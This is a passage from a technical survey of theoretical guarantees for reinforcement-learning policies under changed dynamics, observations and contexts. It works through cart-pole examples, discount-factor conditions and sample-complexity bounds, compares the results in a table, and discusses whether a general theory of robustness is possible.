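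$$f^{c}(s, a) \approx f^{c_0}(s, a) + \frac{\partial f^{c_0}(s, a)}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0),$$

where $f^c(s, a)$ is the next state. They prove that the error in the resulting value estimates grows at most with the square of the distance between $c$ and $c_0$, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. A policy that is nearly optimal for the approximate dynamics is then nearly optimal for the real ones too.

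On the cart-pole, the angular acceleration after a push is about 14.6 divided by the length of the pole in metres:

| Pole length | True acceleration | Straight-line prediction from 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 m | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| 1.2 m | 12.2 | 11.7 |
| 2 m | 7.3 | 0 |

The prediction is very accurate for a slightly longer pole, but for a pole twice as long it implies that pushing the cart has no effect on the pole.

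The theorem also restricts the discount factor. In the deterministic case it requires at least

$$\gamma < \frac{1}{L_f\,(1 + L_\pi)},$$

where $L_f$ limits how much one step of the dynamics can stretch differences in state and action, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the action changes with the state. Take the one-number system from earlier sections, which drifts away from its target by 5 per cent a step while the policy removes a tenth of the distance. Then $L_f = 1.05$ and $L_\pi = 0.1$, so $\gamma$ must be below 0.87, which means looking about seven steps ahead. In fact the policy stabilises this system. The condition counts the policy's corrections as a further source of error, so it excludes many of the controllers that engineers would want to certify.

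Chapman and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that alters each recorded step to what it would have been in a nearby context. On a small grid world, where they could compute the values exactly, the error grew with the square of the distance, as the theorem predicts. They then trained ten SAC policies per method on simulated control tasks. Their method usually beat training in one context, and mostly did about as well as domain randomisation over nearby contexts without needing data from them. But when the half-cheetah had to run faster than 2.6, for example, policies from ordinary training did best. Only the goal varied in the half-cheetah and Ant tests, while a pendulum test also varied gravity.

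All these policies received the context as an input. An engineer who doesn't know the floor's friction could not supply it. Contact also breaks the smoothness assumption, because a tiny change in leg length can determine whether a foot touches the ground.

### How much experience a learner needs

Another large body of theory bounds how many episodes an algorithm needs before its policy is nearly optimal in the environment where it learns. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys these results. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the best possible number is about

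$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of return. If one divides each of the cart-pole's four readings into ten levels, there are 10,000 states. For 500 steps and a permitted loss of 50, the formula gives a billion episodes.

Other guarantees depend on the number $d$ of features instead of the number of states, but they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in features known beforehand. Steier warns against applying them to the features a deep network learns, since these may not satisfy the assumption and the guarantees would then give false confidence.

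### The guarantees side by side

The table includes two kinds of result from earlier sections, the value-difference inequality for changed dynamics and certificates against disturbed observations.

| Result | What may vary | Main assumptions | What it guarantees | Informative for a deep network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-difference inequality | Dynamics | Known limit on the change in every state | Limit on the loss of return | Rarely |
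| Observation certificates | Sensor readings | Known error limit, same physics | Unchanged actions or a minimum return | Yes, for small errors or short episodes |
| Robust decision processes | Dynamics | True rule in the set, rectangular set, finite list of states | Worst-case return | No |
| Regularisation (Derman and colleagues) | Rewards and dynamics | As above, with sets of a simple shape | Worst-case return | No, but a cheap training penalty |
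| PAC-Bayes for control (Zitouni and colleagues) | Which episodes occur | Same environment, mixing time not underestimated | Average return of policies drawn from the posterior | Sometimes |
| Verifiable rewards (Zhu and colleagues) | Which prompts and answers occur | Same distribution, independent prompts, tiny update | Expected accuracy | Yes |
| Smooth contexts (Chapman and colleagues) | Physics or goal, near the training context | Smoothness, known derivatives, low discount factor | Nearly optimal policy | No |
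| Learning bounds (Steier) | Which episodes occur | Few states or known features | Nearly optimal policy after enough episodes | No |

The results that cover changed physics give no useful numerical guarantee for most deep networks. The best numerical guarantee is for language models, and it does not apply when conditions change.

### Two views of what is missing

On one view, a general theory is possible if researchers find the right assumptions. Bounds for large networks looked hopeless while they depended on the number of parameters, but became useful once researchers measured the size of the update instead. Choosing a different quantity to measure might also work for changed environments. Steier's list of open problems includes a step in this direction, which is to prove guarantees for very large networks under conditions that researchers can check from data. Current results rely on conditions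 that they can rarely check in practice.

The other view is that theories are possible only for restricted classes of problems, such as one theory for smooth mechanical systems and another for puzzles with exact rules. Chapman and colleagues say that generalising from a few contexts is impossible without enough structure and prior information, and Kirk and colleagues say much the same about contextual structure alone. The cart with a reversed motor is a simple example that supports this view, and Malik and colleagues' tree of environments shows that even requiring the environments to be similar isn't always enough.

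Both sides of the debate over a general theory of robustness accept that guarantees need some assumption, but they disagree about whether a single one could cover walking robots, camera images and power grids and still imply a useful numerical guarantee. Smoothness fails whenever contact matters. Requiring the policy to correct small deviations would exclude simulated walkers that score well even though their trajectories diverge. A general assumption would therefore have to concern only the part of the state that affects the reward, and that part differs from task to task. No proof rules out a general theory, but every informative numerical guarantee so far has come from a narrow class of problems, so it is safer to expect such guarantees only for narrow classes.
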